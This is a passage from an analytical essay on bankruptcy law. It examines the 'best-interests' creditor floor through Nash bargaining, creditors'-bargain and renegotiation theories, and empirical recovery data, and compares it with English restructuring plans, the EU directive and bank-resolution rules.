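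Legal theorists distinguish property rules, under which nobody can take a person's right without consent, from liability rules, under which others can take the right if they pay a price set by law. *Bankruptcy's Cathedral* (2019) argues that bankruptcy is valuable because it replaces property rules with liability rules. In the paper's account, property rules may protect investors efficiently in a healthy company, but liability rules are more suitable for one in distress. The best-interests test fits this description, because an outvoted supplier loses its right to refuse the settlement and the floor is the lowest price the plan can pay for that right. But if that price equals the supplier's liquidation payment, the supplier gets no share of the surplus.

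### Where the law departs from the theory

Bargaining theory treats individual rationality as a condition on the outcome, whereas the floor in bankruptcy law is a right that each creditor can waive by accepting the plan. A plan can therefore lawfully pay an accepting creditor less than its liquidation amount. The creditor may have sensible reasons to accept, such as the future sales that the Morris White suppliers wanted or a belief that the liquidation estimate is too high. A theorist who counted every benefit might find these deals individually rational, although future sales don't count under section 1129(a)(7).

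The law also compares the plan with a collective liquidation, though a fast creditor acting alone might recover much more. Tabb (2021), in *What's Wrong with Chapter 11?*, recalls a client whose entire business ran on one large computer. A creditor with a court judgment refused to accept payment over time and sent the sheriff to seize the machine. Tabb was waiting at the bankruptcy clerk's office and filed the case when the sheriff arrived. The filing triggered the automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting on their own. The company reorganized, and all its creditors recovered a substantial percentage of what they were owed. Without the filing, according to Tabb, everyone except that creditor would have received nothing.

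The two alternatives can be far apart. Suppose the example company has eighty suppliers, each with a claim of $1m, and $10m is left after the bank is paid. If the suppliers race to seize assets, the first ten are paid in full and the other seventy get nothing. A supplier that knows it will be among the first ten expects $1m from the race, but its floor under the best-interests test is $125,000. A plan that pays it $200,000 passes the test but leaves it $800,000 worse off than the race would have.

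For a supplier that doesn't know its place in the queue, the race is a one-in-eight chance of $1m, worth $125,000 on average before legal costs. So in this simple case, the floor is individually rational for such a supplier. The creditors' bargain theory, discussed below, rests on similar reasoning.

Finally, the comparison starts after the company has failed. A supplier with a $1m claim and a floor of $125,000 has already lost $875,000 before anyone considers whether the plan makes it worse off. The original debt affects the floor, because it determines the supplier's share of a liquidation, but the debt itself isn't the baseline.

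### Splitting the $40m

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the two-party bargaining problem in 1950. It selects the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If utility is simply money, the unsecured creditors and the owners solve

$$\max \; (x_U - 10)(x_O - 0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_U + x_O = 50.$$

The product is largest when the gains are equal, so each side gains $20m. The unsecured creditors receive $30m, or 37.5 cents on the dollar, and the owners receive $20m.

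Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. The parties leave no available gain unused. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. The result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility. Removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

The table compares this solution with the other divisions of the example company's value, after the bank has received its $50m.

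| | Unsecured creditors | Owners | Unsecured dividend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chapter 7 liquidation | $10m | $0 | 12.5% |
| The company's plan | $16m | $34m | 20% |
| Nash solution, if liquidation would leave $6m | $28m | $22m | 35% |
| Nash solution, if liquidation would leave $10m | $30m | $20m | 37.5% |
| Absolute priority | $50m | $0 | 62.5% |

If the company's appraiser lowers the estimated sale price by $4m, the unsecured creditors' floor falls from $10m to $6m, and the Nash solution pays them $28m instead of $30m. A supplier with a $1m claim loses $25,000, even though both payments are far above the floor. A low liquidation estimate can therefore be worth money to the owners even when no court would reject the plan. This depends on the creditors believing the estimate, or expecting a court to rely on it. If they have their own good appraiser, the company's figure may have little effect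 on the negotiations.

The Nash solution is flawed as a standard of fairness because its split need not depend on how much the company owes. Suppose the unsecured debt were $35m instead of $80m. The company would then be solvent, with $85m of debt and a value of $100m. A liquidation would still leave $10m for the unsecured creditors, so the Nash solution would still give them $30m and the owners $20m. Yet the company could pay these creditors in full and have $15m left for the owners, which is what absolute priority requires. It is hard to see why the owners should get another $5m just because a liquidation would have been bad for everyone.

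The solution also favors the side that is less afraid of failure. If the unsecured creditors' utility grew with the square root of the money they received, while the owners still cared only about the average amount, the creditors would get about $27.8m instead of $30m. A small supplier that might itself go bankrupt would often be the more fearful side, but this has no bearing on what it deserves.

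Nash's solution is more plausible as a rough prediction, but then the disagreement point has to be what the parties really expect if talks fail. That may be something other than a Chapter 7 liquidation. Suppose the unsecured creditors think that rejecting the plan will lead with probability $p$ to another plan that follows absolute priority, and otherwise to a break-up. Without a deal they expect $10m + $40m × $p$. The solution becomes

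$$x_U = 30 + 20p, \qquad x_O = 20 - 20p.$$

If each result is equally likely, the unsecured creditors would receive $40m and the owners $10m. The absolute priority rule can therefore raise what a class receives even when the class accepts the plan and no court applies the rule.

The company's plan gives the unsecured creditors $16m, which looks like a poor deal on these numbers. They might still accept it if they are scattered and cannot afford to prepare a plan of their own. We can model this by giving the parties unequal bargaining weights, so that the unsecured creditors get a share $\alpha$ of the surplus and $x_U = 10 + 40\alpha$. The company's plan corresponds to a weight of 15%. But every outcome in the range corresponds to some weight, so a weight calculated afterwards does not explain the bargain.

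### Threats and delay

In 1953, Nash published a model in which the disagreement point is itself a choice. Each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The combined effect of the threats becomes the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains as before. For the example company,

$$x_U = \frac{50 + d_U - d_O}{2}.$$

How the surplus is split depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a party can benefit from a threat that would hurt itself, provided it would hurt the other side more. Suppose the unsecured creditors could bring a lawsuit that would cost the owners $5m and themselves $1m. With that threat, the disagreement payoffs are $9m for the creditors and a loss of $5m for the owners. The creditors' share rises from $30m to $32m without a lawsuit.

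The owners may have less to lose by carrying out a threat, because they already get nothing in a liquidation. If they could credibly threaten to neglect the machinery, so that the unsecured creditors would get only $2m in a liquidation, the owners' share would rise from $20m to $24m.

The assumption that everyone can commit to these threats is a strong one. Once talks have failed, a creditor has little reason to spend $1m on a lawsuit that brings it nothing. But some threats are believable, such as a judgment creditor's threat to seize a computer, because the creditor expects to be paid from the sale.

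Bankruptcy law removes many of these threats. The automatic stay prevents creditors from seizing assets, and a trustee, rather than the owners, would run a Chapter 7 liquidation. This seems like a good reason to base the floor on an orderly liquidation under fixed rules. If the floor depended on what would actually happen after negotiations failed, creditors would have less protection whenever the other side could make that outcome worse for them.

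Delay is harder to deal with, because the best-interests test uses values on the plan's effective date, which may be long after the company files for bankruptcy. Suppose the example company loses $5m of cash during the case. Its going-concern value falls to $95m, and a liquidation would leave $5m for the unsecured creditors. Their floor falls from 12.5 cents to 6.25 cents on the dollar, so a plan that pays seven cents would pass the test, even though they would have received more if the company had been liquidated when it filed.

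The surplus is still $40m, because the company's value has fallen by the same amount in both scenarios. The Nash solution therefore still gives the owners $20m, while the unsecured creditors' share falls from $30m to $25m. On these assumptions, the unsecured creditors bear the whole loss, and the owners have no financial reason to hurry.

Some evidence suggests that owners do delay. Bris, Welch and Zhu (2004), in a draft of *The Costs of Bankruptcy*, found that managers with larger stakes in their companies took longer to file a reorganization plan. *Optimal Debt and Equity Values* (2007) uses a theoretical model to show that a borrower captures most of the benefit of reorganization if it controls when to reorganize and whether to liquidate. In the model, lenders can restore the best overall outcome by taking control themselves.

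Schwarcz (2025), in *Bankruptcy's Redistributive Policies*, proposes a viability test at the start of a Chapter 11 case. A company that was unlikely to reorganize successfully would have to liquidate immediately, before the case used up money that could go to creditors. This would address the falling floor directly. The main difficulty is that the court would have to judge viability when it knew least about the company, and liquidating a viable business by mistake would destroy the entire surplus.

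### The agreement that creditors might have made

A bargaining solution starts from the parties' positions after the company has failed. In 1982, Thomas Jackson introduced a theory with a much earlier starting point, the creditors' bargain, arguing that bankruptcy law should mirror the agreement creditors would make among themselves if they could negotiate in advance.

According to Barry Adler's *The Creditors' Bargain Revisited* (2018), Jackson starts from the premise that creditors as a group prefer a collective process to a "grab race" for assets, particularly if the race might destroy a viable business. The eighty suppliers would all agree not to race if they decided before knowing who would be fastest.

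Creditors who agree to a collective process have no obvious reason to give up anything else. The theory is therefore paired with the Butner principle, named after the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Butner v. United States*. As *Bankruptcy Minimalism* summarizes it, state law creates and defines property interests, and courts should respect them in bankruptcy unless some federal policy requires a change. On this view, the bank keeps the benefit of its lien and the unsecured creditors keep their place ahead of the owners. Absolute priority then seems to follow, and the unsecured creditors of the example company get all $50m.

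*United States v. Whiting Pools* (1983) shows how much value the collective process can save. Whiting Pools, which sold and serviced swimming pools, owed about $92,000 in taxes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a lien for that amount and seized the company's equipment, vehicles and inventory. The property would have sold for at most $35,000 in a liquidation, but it was worth $162,876 in the company's hands. The Supreme Court required the IRS to return it. Tabb points out that paying the IRS in full would then leave about $70,000 for other creditors and owners.

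Taking the seizure as the disagreement point, the surplus was about $128,000. An equal split would have given the IRS almost $99,000, but it was owed only $92,000, so it would have received that amount. Nash's solution and absolute priority therefore agree in this case. But one of Tabb's proposed reforms would limit secured creditors to foreclosure value. A lender in the IRS's position would then have a secured claim for only $35,000, leaving much more of the surplus for others. This would still be individually rational for the lender, so the choice between these rules depends on more than the floor.

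The usual complaint about Jackson's theory is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. A supplier who never agreed to a collective process hasn't promised anything, even if it might have agreed under other circumstances. The objection is especially serious for people who never chose to become creditors. The asbestos claimants in *Quigley* didn't lend money or sell goods on credit, so they never had a chance to negotiate over what would happen in a bankruptcy.

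Defenders of the theory can answer that they use the imagined agreement to test whether a rule is reasonable, not as a promise that binds anyone. Lenders and large suppliers also know the rules in advance and can charge more if they expect to recover less. This answer works reasonably well for a bank, but an injured worker couldn't set terms in advance, so only the argument that the rule is fair remains. The floor supports that argument because it limits how much the worker can lose to a majority vote.

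Adler's article describes a long debate over whether creditors could contract for a collective process themselves. Some scholars urge the law to permit it, and others point to obstacles. The example company's suppliers sell to it at different times and on different terms. Each new supplier would have to join the agreement, and one that stayed out could still try to seize the company's assets. A lender with a large loan also has much more reason to negotiate such terms than a supplier with one unpaid invoice.

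### Casey's renegotiation theory

Anthony Casey's *Chapter 11's Renegotiation Framework and the Purpose of Corporate Bankruptcy* (2020) makes a more fundamental criticism of Jackson's theory. People with perfect information and no bargaining costs would agree on efficient rules for almost anything, so the claim that creditors would have agreed to efficient bankruptcy rules doesn't help identify those rules. Companies and their creditors can't write complete contracts for financial distress, because there are too many parties and too many possible events, some of which they could never prove to a court. In Casey's view, lawmakers following Jackson's theory would have to write the complete contract themselves, although they face the same uncertainty.

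Casey argues instead that Chapter 11 exists to help the parties renegotiate after trouble arrives. Once a supplier has built machinery that is useful to only one customer, for instance, that customer can exploit the supplier's dependence, and others may be able to exploit the customer in turn. Chapter 11 lets one party make certain decisions, subject to conditions and court supervision. Casey compares these limits to guardrails that leave the parties room to bargain but prevent extreme forms of this exploitation, known as hold-up.

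The best-interests test fits into this account as one of the guardrails. The account also explains why the law leaves a wide range of outcomes open, since the parties are supposed to choose among them.

Casey's view of existing rights is more controversial. He thinks bankruptcy law achieves its purpose by interfering with nonbankruptcy entitlements, and that these entitlements deserve no special deference. But he thinks the law should interfere only when doing so creates more value than it destroys, counting any harm outside bankruptcy. If banks expected courts to take their collateral for the benefit of other creditors, they might lend less or charge more, and Casey would count that as a harm.

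The $10m floor limits redistribution, but it doesn't settle who should get the $40m surplus. That surplus exists whether the unsecured creditors receive $16m or $50m, as long as the business survives and the choice doesn't harm future lending. A judge who gives no special weight to liens and priorities also needs a starting point other than the floor, because the bank's lien and the Chapter 7 payment order determine how much a liquidation would leave for the unsecured creditors.

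Jackson and Casey may also be closer than the labels suggest. Casey acknowledges that Baird and Jackson allowed departures from existing rights for a good bankruptcy-related reason. (Baird has since criticized the theory he helped develop.) *Bankruptcy Minimalism* continues to defend a narrow focus on the creditors' collective problem and describes the Supreme Court as regularly embracing the spirit of *Butner*. In practice, Jackson and Casey disagree mostly about how good the reason for a departure has to be.

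### What happens to the chance of a recovery

Casey (2011), in *The Creditors' Bargain and Option-Preservation Priority in Chapter 11*, argued that Jackson's theory may not lead to absolute priority, although it is usually thought to. Outside bankruptcy, junior creditors receive any future value above what the company owes to senior creditors. This right resembles a call option, which lets its holder buy something later at a fixed price. Absolute priority removes that right. Baird and Rasmussen raised essentially the same objection on behalf of shareholders.

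Suppose the example company has fallen in value to $48m, and in two years it is equally likely to be worth $20m or $76m. The bank's claim is still $50m. Absolute priority gives the bank the whole company now. If everybody waited, the bank would receive $20m or $50m, and the unsecured creditors would receive nothing or $26m. Ignoring interest, waiting is worth $35m to the bank and $13m to the unsecured creditors. Absolute priority transfers that $13m to the bank.

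The best-interests test doesn't protect this value. A liquidation now would bring in less than $48m, all of which would go to the bank, so the unsecured creditors have a floor of zero. One way to preserve their $13m would be to give the bank the company but give the unsecured creditors the right to buy it for $50m after two years. They would buy it if it were worth $76m and otherwise let the right expire.

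The bank can fairly reply that the company has defaulted, so outside bankruptcy the bank could foreclose and end the unsecured creditors' chance of a recovery. Whether preserving the option harms the bank depends on how much foreclosure would raise. If foreclosure would raise only $30m, the bank's $35m position is better than its alternative, and both groups gain from keeping the business alive. If the bank could sell the whole company for close to $48m, preserving the option would cost it about $13m. Both sides can appeal to their rights outside bankruptcy, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what would have happened there.

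Casey and Morrison (2017) took a different view in the wider reform debate, arguing in *Beyond Options* that protecting options is neither necessary nor sufficient for a well-functioning bankruptcy system. They would rather cash out the junior holders' rights with as little court involvement as possible. A cash-out is attractive because a two-year option prolongs the dispute for two years, but somebody still has to decide whether the chance of recovery is worth $13m or much less.

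Boone and Casey (2024), in *A Primer on Option Valuation in Restructuring*, returned to the case for preserving option value, including its effect on how people behave before bankruptcy. Owners who expect a restructuring to wipe out their chance of a recovery have a reason to postpone it or take a large risk with the company's remaining money, which may leave creditors with a less valuable company. This seems a stronger reason to give junior claimants something than the claim that they are entitled to it, though it would be easier to assess with evidence of how many owners file earlier under more generous rules.

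### What creditors and owners have actually received

The draft by Bris, Welch and Zhu is one of the few close studies of ordinary companies as well as large ones. They collected 225 Chapter 11 cases and 61 Chapter 7 cases filed from 1995 to 2001 in Arizona and the Southern District of New York. They excluded prepackaged cases, consolidated subsidiaries of the same company, and used nearly every remaining corporate case with enough data.

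| | Chapter 7 | Chapter 11 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 61 | 225 |
| Assets left before fees, as a share of assets declared at the start (median) | 1% to 38% | 87% |
| The same share (mean) | 17% to 80% | 107% |
| Unsecured creditors' recovery | rarely anything | about a third to a half |

The Chapter 7 figures for assets are ranges because secured creditors often take their collateral separately, leaving the bankruptcy court with no record of its value. The figures for unsecured creditors don't have this problem. About half of the Chapter 7 cases had no secured creditors. Unsecured creditors still got nothing in 91% of these cases, and their average recovery across all of them was 3.7%.

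This result doesn't show that unsecured creditors receive far more in Chapter 11 than the best-interests test guarantees, because the test compares a plan with a liquidation of the same company, while Bris and colleagues had to compare different companies. Suppose the example company reorganizes and pays 37.5 cents, while another company, which could pay nothing under either chapter, liquidates. The gap between them is 37.5 cents, but reorganization improved the first company's payment by only 25 cents, because liquidation would have paid 12.5.

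The median Chapter 11 company in the study was about ten times as large as the median Chapter 7 company, but the typical Chapter 7 company was only slightly more indebted relative to its assets. Bris and colleagues concluded that neither size nor debt explained the difference in recoveries. But it is harder to measure whether a business can still make a profit, and managers presumably know something about that when they choose a chapter. Some cases also change chapters. The largest Chapter 7 case in the sample began in Chapter 11, and the judge converted it after secured creditors persuaded him that the company had no good reorganization plan.

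The Chapter 11 figures may also be too optimistic. They rely on values that the companies reported when they left bankruptcy, and the companies, their lawyers and junior creditors all had reasons to report high ones. Of 130 companies whose later history the researchers could trace, 67 continued independently, three merged, 42 were eventually liquidated, 17 moved into Chapter 7 and one filed for Chapter 11 again. A supplier who received notes reportedly worth forty cents on the dollar may have collected much less.

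The draft called Chapter 7 much more expensive than Chapter 11. The published 2006 version more cautiously finds that Chapter 7 appears to be no faster or cheaper in direct expenses. It still finds that Chapter 11 seems to preserve assets better and lets creditors recover relatively more. That conclusion seems reasonable, as long as one doesn't attribute the whole gap in recoveries to reorganization.

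Average recoveries also hide a large difference between big and small companies. Baird, Bris and Zhu report that unsecured creditors in Chapter 11 typically collect half of what they are owed if the business has assets above $5m, and usually nothing if it has less than $200,000. In small cases, the largest unsecured debts are taxes with priority. The people who run the business are often personally liable for these taxes, so they benefit when the company pays. An owner can therefore gain from a small reorganization even when it follows the order of priority exactly and gives ordinary creditors nothing.

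Other researchers have studied how often companies depart from absolute priority. Finance scholars usually call these departures "violations", though they are lawful if the affected class accepts the plan. Bris and colleagues report that Franks and Torous found frequent departures in a sample of 30 companies in 1989, and they list several later studies that found the same. The size of the departure matters most for the surplus, but a count treats a plan that leaves the owners $100,000 the same as one that leaves them $34m. A count also can't show whether anyone received less than the floor, because it is based on comparing payments with the original debts and their ranking.

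In the draft's own results, departures were more common when managers owned more of the company, as one would expect if owners with control can bargain for a share. They were less common when there were many secured creditors, and unsecured creditors also recovered less in those cases. Departures also varied by judge. These are correlations from two courts, and companies with many secured lenders may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure.

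Part of the surplus goes to the direct costs of bankruptcy rather than to creditors or owners. Earlier studies listed in the draft put these costs at about 4% of firm value for eleven railroads and 7.5% for nineteen other companies. A later study of 48 cases found professional fees of 1.4% of assets. These percentages use different bases, but for a company worth $100m they imply costs of very roughly $1m to $8m, up to a fifth of the example company's $40m surplus. The two courts in the draft approved almost all the expenses professionals requested.

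Most of this evidence is old, and practice has changed considerably. Ellias notes in *Has Chapter 11 Become More Expensive?* that cases that once took years now finish in months. In 2021, Tabb complained mainly about secured lenders, who he thought had effectively captured the process through sales they controlled. If he is right, studies of how much shareholders extracted from creditors in the 1980s and 1990s may be a poor guide to who gets the surplus today.

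Ellias also describes how many companies now try a "liability management transaction" before filing. The company typically uses gaps in its loan contracts to borrow new money or obtain more time. This can change the floor before a bankruptcy case starts. If the example company borrowed $10m against its assets, spent the money on operating losses and then filed, the new lender and the bank would take the entire $60m in a liquidation, so the unsecured creditors' floor would be zero.

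## Legal minimums built on other counterfactuals

Chapter 11 uses a Chapter 7 liquidation as the baseline for every plan, even when nobody expects a liquidation. Other laws use different baselines, and the choice can change the legal minimum a great deal. In the example company, the unsecured creditors get $10m if the plan fails and a trustee breaks up the business, but $50m if the failed plan is replaced by one that follows absolute priority.

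### The most likely alternative in England

Under English law, the baseline is whichever of these would really happen. Since June 2020, a company in financial difficulty has been able to propose a restructuring plan under Part 26A of the Companies Act 2006. Its creditors vote in classes, and a class accepts the plan if creditors holding at least 75% of the value voted support it. Section 901G lets a court impose the plan on a class that rejects it, on two conditions.

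Under Condition A, the plan may not leave any member of the dissenting class "any worse off" than in the "relevant alternative", which is whatever the court considers most likely to happen to the company if the court refuses the plan. Condition B requires a yes vote from at least one class that, in that alternative, would receive a payment or have a genuine economic interest in the company, so a friendly class with no such interest can't satisfy it.

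The relevant alternative varies from case to case. In the Court of Appeal's *Saipem SpA & Ors v Petrofac Limited & Anor* (2025), it was liquidation of the whole energy-services group. According to R3's case summary, *Re Hurricane Energy plc* (2021), Hurricane Energy could have traded profitably for at least another year without its plan. The court refused the plan because it didn't meet Condition A. A Chapter 7 comparison would have counted the company's prospects only to the extent that a buyer would pay for them.

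A realistic baseline better reflects what creditors give up, but the statute bases the floor on the single most likely outcome, not an average. Suppose that if the example company's plan is rejected, there is a 49% chance of an absolute-priority plan and a 51% chance of a break-up. The unsecured creditors' expected recovery is then $29.6m, but their floor is only $10m. If the chance of the absolute-priority plan rises to 51%, the floor jumps to $50m.

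The parties can also influence what is likely. Saipem and Samsung, which opposed Petrofac's plans, argued at trial that the relevant alternative was a different plan they had offered. But the investors providing new money said they wouldn't accept less. One of them, Nut Tree, represented funds that had bought Petrofac's secured debt cheaply enough to make some profit even in a liquidation, so its threat to walk away was believable. Saipem and Samsung dropped the argument on appeal. A creditor can't lower a fixed liquidation baseline just by refusing to negotiate.

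Condition A protects everyone in the dissenting class, including members who voted yes, but it doesn't protect a creditor who votes no in a class that accepts. That creditor must rely on the judge's general discretion. The Court of Appeal's *Kington S.À.R.L. & Ors v Thames Water Utilities Holdings Limited & Anor* (2025) explains that a court asks whether the majority fairly represented the class, whether it was coercing the minority, and whether a creditor could reasonably approve the plan. In an earlier case about a similar procedure, a judge thought a court was unlikely to approve terms that would probably pay some creditors less than a winding-up. So an outvoted creditor may receive much the same protection as under Chapter 11, but has no right to it.

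If a plan fails Condition A, the court can't impose it on the dissenting class, however much support it has from other classes. Great Annual Savings won unanimous support from twelve of its fifteen classes of creditors, but two classes voted against its plan. The main dispute was whether the company had proved that those two classes would be no worse off, and the court refused the plan, according to R3 (2023).

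### Which losses count

Petrofac, Saipem and Samsung were partners in a disastrous project to expand a refinery in Thailand. Under Petrofac's plans, Samsung would have received about 10.2% of a $92.8m claim, compared with at most 9.3% in a liquidation. Saipem and Samsung's other claims would have received about 1.4%, compared with almost nothing in a liquidation. The two companies argued that the plans would still leave them worse off than a liquidation, which would remove a competitor and, they estimated, bring them about $340m in profits.

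The Court of Appeal held that Condition A compares the financial value of a creditor's existing rights in the relevant alternative with the value of the rights it receives in return. Saipem and Samsung had no right to make Petrofac stop competing with them, so profits lost to that competition didn't count. The trial judge had reached the same result by calling those profits too remote, but the appeal judges found no basis in the statute for a remoteness test.

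The same rule can work against a company. Great Annual Savings argued that its plan would benefit the tax authority, HMRC, because the company would keep trading and paying tax. The judge refused to count those future taxes. He also doubted that they depended on the plan, since the company's employees and customers would probably go elsewhere. Like the Morris White suppliers' future sales, the future taxes weren't payment of the old debt.

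On claims against third parties, the English test is close to the broad reading in *Quigley*. If a plan makes creditors release a guarantor or a financial adviser, the court has to count the value of the claims they lose.

Limiting the comparison to rights keeps it manageable, because otherwise a judge would have to forecast competition in the energy industry before approving a plan. It also gives "no worse off" a rather technical meaning. The trial judge accepted that the competitive advantage was worth far more to Saipem and Samsung than anything the plans offered them. The appeal judges left harm of this kind to be considered at the later stage, when a court decides whether to approve a plan that has met both conditions.

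### Why passing the test is not enough

English disputes are now mainly about that later stage. In *Bondco PLC* (2024), usually known as *Adler*, the Court of Appeal overturned the approval of a plan to wind down the Adler property group. It held that Condition A is necessary but not sufficient, and that a court imposing a plan on one class for the benefit of others must also consider how the plan divides the value above the relevant alternative.

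The problem in *Adler* was timing and risk. The group's noteholders ranked equally, but their notes fell due on different dates. According to South Square's *Court of Appeal Overturns Adler Restructuring Plan*, a German insolvency would have made all the notes due at once and paid them in equal proportion. The plan departed from that equal treatment without a good reason.

A simplified example shows why this matters even when the test is met for everyone. Two groups each hold $100m of notes, one due next year and the other in five years. An insolvency would raise $130m and pay each group $65m. The company expects a slower sale to raise $200m, enough to pay both groups in full on their due dates. If the sale raises only $170m, the first group will still be paid its $100m, leaving $70m for the second. The second group receives more than the $65m it would get in an insolvency, but it bears the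 whole shortfall. Equal sharing would have given each group $85m.

Unequal treatment can be acceptable for reasons such as a creditor providing new money or supplying something essential. But support from the other classes doesn't justify it. Clifford Chance's *Key Takeaways from the Adler Group's UK Restructuring Plan Appeal* (2024) noted that the level of support within assenting classes is irrelevant to whether a court should bind a dissenting one.

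Thames Water's plan raised the question of what a plan must give a class that would receive nothing in the relevant alternative. The water company's Class A lenders were owed about £16bn, and its Class B lenders, who ranked behind them, were owed about £1bn. The company's expert valued the business at £14.7bn, which would leave nothing for Class B. The Class B lenders' expert valued it at £21.5bn, enough to cover both classes. The trial judge preferred the lower figure, which meant that Class B had nothing to lose.

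The plan postponed repayment of the old loans and allowed up to £3bn of new borrowing, to give the company time to find investors for a fuller restructuring. Class B would keep receiving interest, whereas it would have received nothing without the plan, so the plan met Condition A. The company's lawyer argued that lenders with no economic stake in the business had no claim to the plan's benefits beyond a token payment.

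The Court of Appeal rejected this as a fixed rule. The plan needed Class B's agreement to wait as much as Class A's, and if it had failed, neither class would have received interest or repayments early in the rescue procedure that would have followed. The judges also preferred to speak of a plan's "benefits" rather than its surplus. A stopgap plan mostly gives the company more time, and the value of that time can't yet be known.

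Class B still lost. It objected mainly to a condition that gave Class A a say over later borrowing, but the condition largely preserved a veto that Class A already had. About 93% of the Class A lenders were also providing the new loans, and that role would have given them a similar say anyway.

The parties in *Petrofac* had a large sum to divide. A liquidation would have raised about $250m, while the company's advisers valued the restructured group at no less than $1.5bn. The $1.25bn difference somewhat overstates what the deal created, because it doesn't deduct the $350m of new money that the plans required. Existing creditors would have written off close to $4bn in return for shares and cash worth $329m. The providers of new money would have received shares worth about $1bn.

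Counting two smaller contributions, investors would have put in about $444m and received $939m, roughly 2.1 times as much. The appeal judges divided a return like this into two parts. If outsiders would have supplied the same money in return for $600m, that much of the investors' return is a cost of the rescue, like legal fees. The other $339m is a share of the gains, and the company has to justify giving it to the investors.

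Petrofac couldn't show what the market price was. It had looked for investors while it still had its old debts, but the relevant price was what they would charge once the debts were gone. In December 2024 the parties had agreed how to divide the new shares, using a notional value of $351m for the whole group, and they didn't revisit the division when the group was later valued at more than four times that. A fee of $7.1m for the lenders who negotiated the deal had become shares worth at least $24m.

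Petrofac's best evidence was that some secured creditors had declined to invest, which would be odd if the terms were so generous. The appeal judges called this a legitimate point, but nobody had explained why those creditors declined. The judges set aside the approval and didn't propose a division of their own.

They also rejected the idea that creditors who would be paid in a liquidation own whatever the business is worth beyond its liquidation value. The business would close in a liquidation, so its going-concern value would belong to nobody. Creditors who want to preserve that value normally have to offer the others something to give up their claims.

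This is a good argument against settling the division by the liquidation payments alone. But it doesn't identify a fair share, and a senior lender can reply that the company promised to repay the lender first out of whatever the company had. Chapter 11 enforces that promise when a class votes against the plan.

England has no absolute priority rule, so the example company's owners might keep some of their shares even if the unsecured class rejected the plan. A judge would want to know what the owners were contributing in return, and if they were contributing nothing, their $34m would be hard to defend.

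### Waldorf's two plans

Waldorf, a British oil and gas producer, proposed a plan that would have delayed repayment to its secured bondholders by two years. HMRC and another company, Capricorn, had unsecured claims of about $104m between them. The plan offered them 5% of that in cash and a possible further payment, and both voted against it, according to CMS's *Waldorf Plan Rejected*. The High Court refused to approve the plan in August 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Restructuring Plans* explains that the company and its bondholders had chosen the 5% without negotiating with the unsecured creditors.

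A judge who has no formula for a fair share can at least check whether the parties really negotiated. But a negotiated figure is good evidence of fairness only if the weaker side had some power to refuse, and cramdown removes much of that power. Many practitioners hoped the Supreme Court would say more about dividing the gains. Waldorf withdrew its appeal, so the Court of Appeal's approach stands for now, according to Restructuring GlobalView's *Waldorf's Withdrawal* (2025).

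Waldorf's second plan supported a $205m sale to Harbour Energy. This time the company used mediation and resolved Capricorn's objections, but HMRC declined to take part, according to Howard Kennedy's *Waldorf's second bite at the cherry*. South Square's *Judgment Hand Down* (2026) describes HMRC's argument that public revenue would suffer because Harbour would use Waldorf's past losses to reduce its own tax bill. The High Court approved the plan on May 5, 2026. According to Milbank's *Re Waldorf Production UK plc* (2026), the court limited the "no worse off" test to the value of the rights that the plan compromised and didn't count the effect of future tax relief. HMRC has sought permission to appeal, according to Ashurst's *Waldorf RP2*.

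HMRC's loss is harder to dismiss than Saipem's, because the old tax debt and the future tax bill are both public revenue. But a tax debt doesn't normally give HMRC a right to stop a buyer from claiming relief that tax law allows. Under the approach in *Petrofac*, a creditor would raise a loss like this at the fairness stage.

### The European Union's two choices

The European Union's Directive 2019/1023 requires member states to let companies restructure before they become insolvent, but it lets each country choose the baseline for the best-interests test. Under Article 2, a country can compare the plan with a liquidation, either piecemeal or by selling the business as a going concern, or with the next-best alternative if the court doesn't confirm the plan. Both comparisons use the country's normal order of payment in a liquidation.

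Unlike the English condition, the directive's test protects each dissenting creditor, including one outvoted within an accepting class. But a court applies the test only if a creditor challenges the plan for failing it, whereas an American court must make the comparison even if nobody objects. A plan that fails the test shouldn't be confirmed. If a creditor wins on appeal after confirmation, a country may let the plan stand and provide compensation instead.

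The directive also lets each country choose what a class can demand when it votes no. Under the standard rule, a form of relative priority, a dissenting class must do at least as well as other classes of the same rank and better than any class below it. A country can require absolute priority instead.

Suppose a company has $50m to divide between senior and junior creditors with claims of $40m each. Absolute priority pays the seniors in full and leaves $10m for the juniors. Read literally, relative priority would let a plan pay the seniors 63 cents on the dollar and the juniors 62 cents. The seniors would then receive $25.2m, which is still far above their floor if a liquidation would raise only $10m.

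This rule is weaker than Swaine's relative priority, under which creditors still ranked ahead of shareholders in the new company. The directive requires only that senior classes be treated better than junior ones, and doesn't say how much better. That flexibility may be useful to a country that wants to let owners stay involved, but it leaves a dissenting senior class relying heavily on the legal minimum.

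### Banks: act first and compare later

A failing bank may run out of money within days, so there is no time for creditors to vote or for a court to hear experts. European law therefore lets a public authority impose losses immediately. Afterwards, an independent valuer checks the minimum by estimating what each shareholder and creditor would have received if ordinary insolvency proceedings had begun on the day the authority acted, without emergency public support. Anyone who did worse receives the difference from a fund that banks pay into. Lawyers call this principle "no creditor worse off".

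The main test of it is Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that ran out of cash in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the authority for large banks in the euro area, wiped out the shareholders and holders of subordinated debt and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Deloitte's provisional valuation had ranged from minus €8.2bn to plus €1.3bn, which indicates how uncertain the bank's value was at the time.

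Deloitte also carried out the later comparison. It concluded that these investors would have recovered nothing in a Spanish insolvency, and in March 2020 the board decided that they were due no compensation. Investors challenged Deloitte's independence and its method, but the EU's General Court dismissed their cases in November 2023.

Using the same firm for both valuations was at least unfortunate, since Deloitte had an interest in not contradicting its earlier work. But much of the result followed from the baseline. Some investors believed that the bank was solvent but short of cash, so they wanted the comparison to be with a bank that survived on emergency loans. The legal baseline is instead a failed bank in forced liquidation, where loans and property usually sell at a large discount.

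The United States has a similar minimum for large financial companies. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take over a failing company and wind it up outside ordinary bankruptcy. Each creditor must receive at least what it would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation if the FDIC had never stepped in, and it cannot demand more. A creditor that disputes the FDIC's decision on its claim can go to court.

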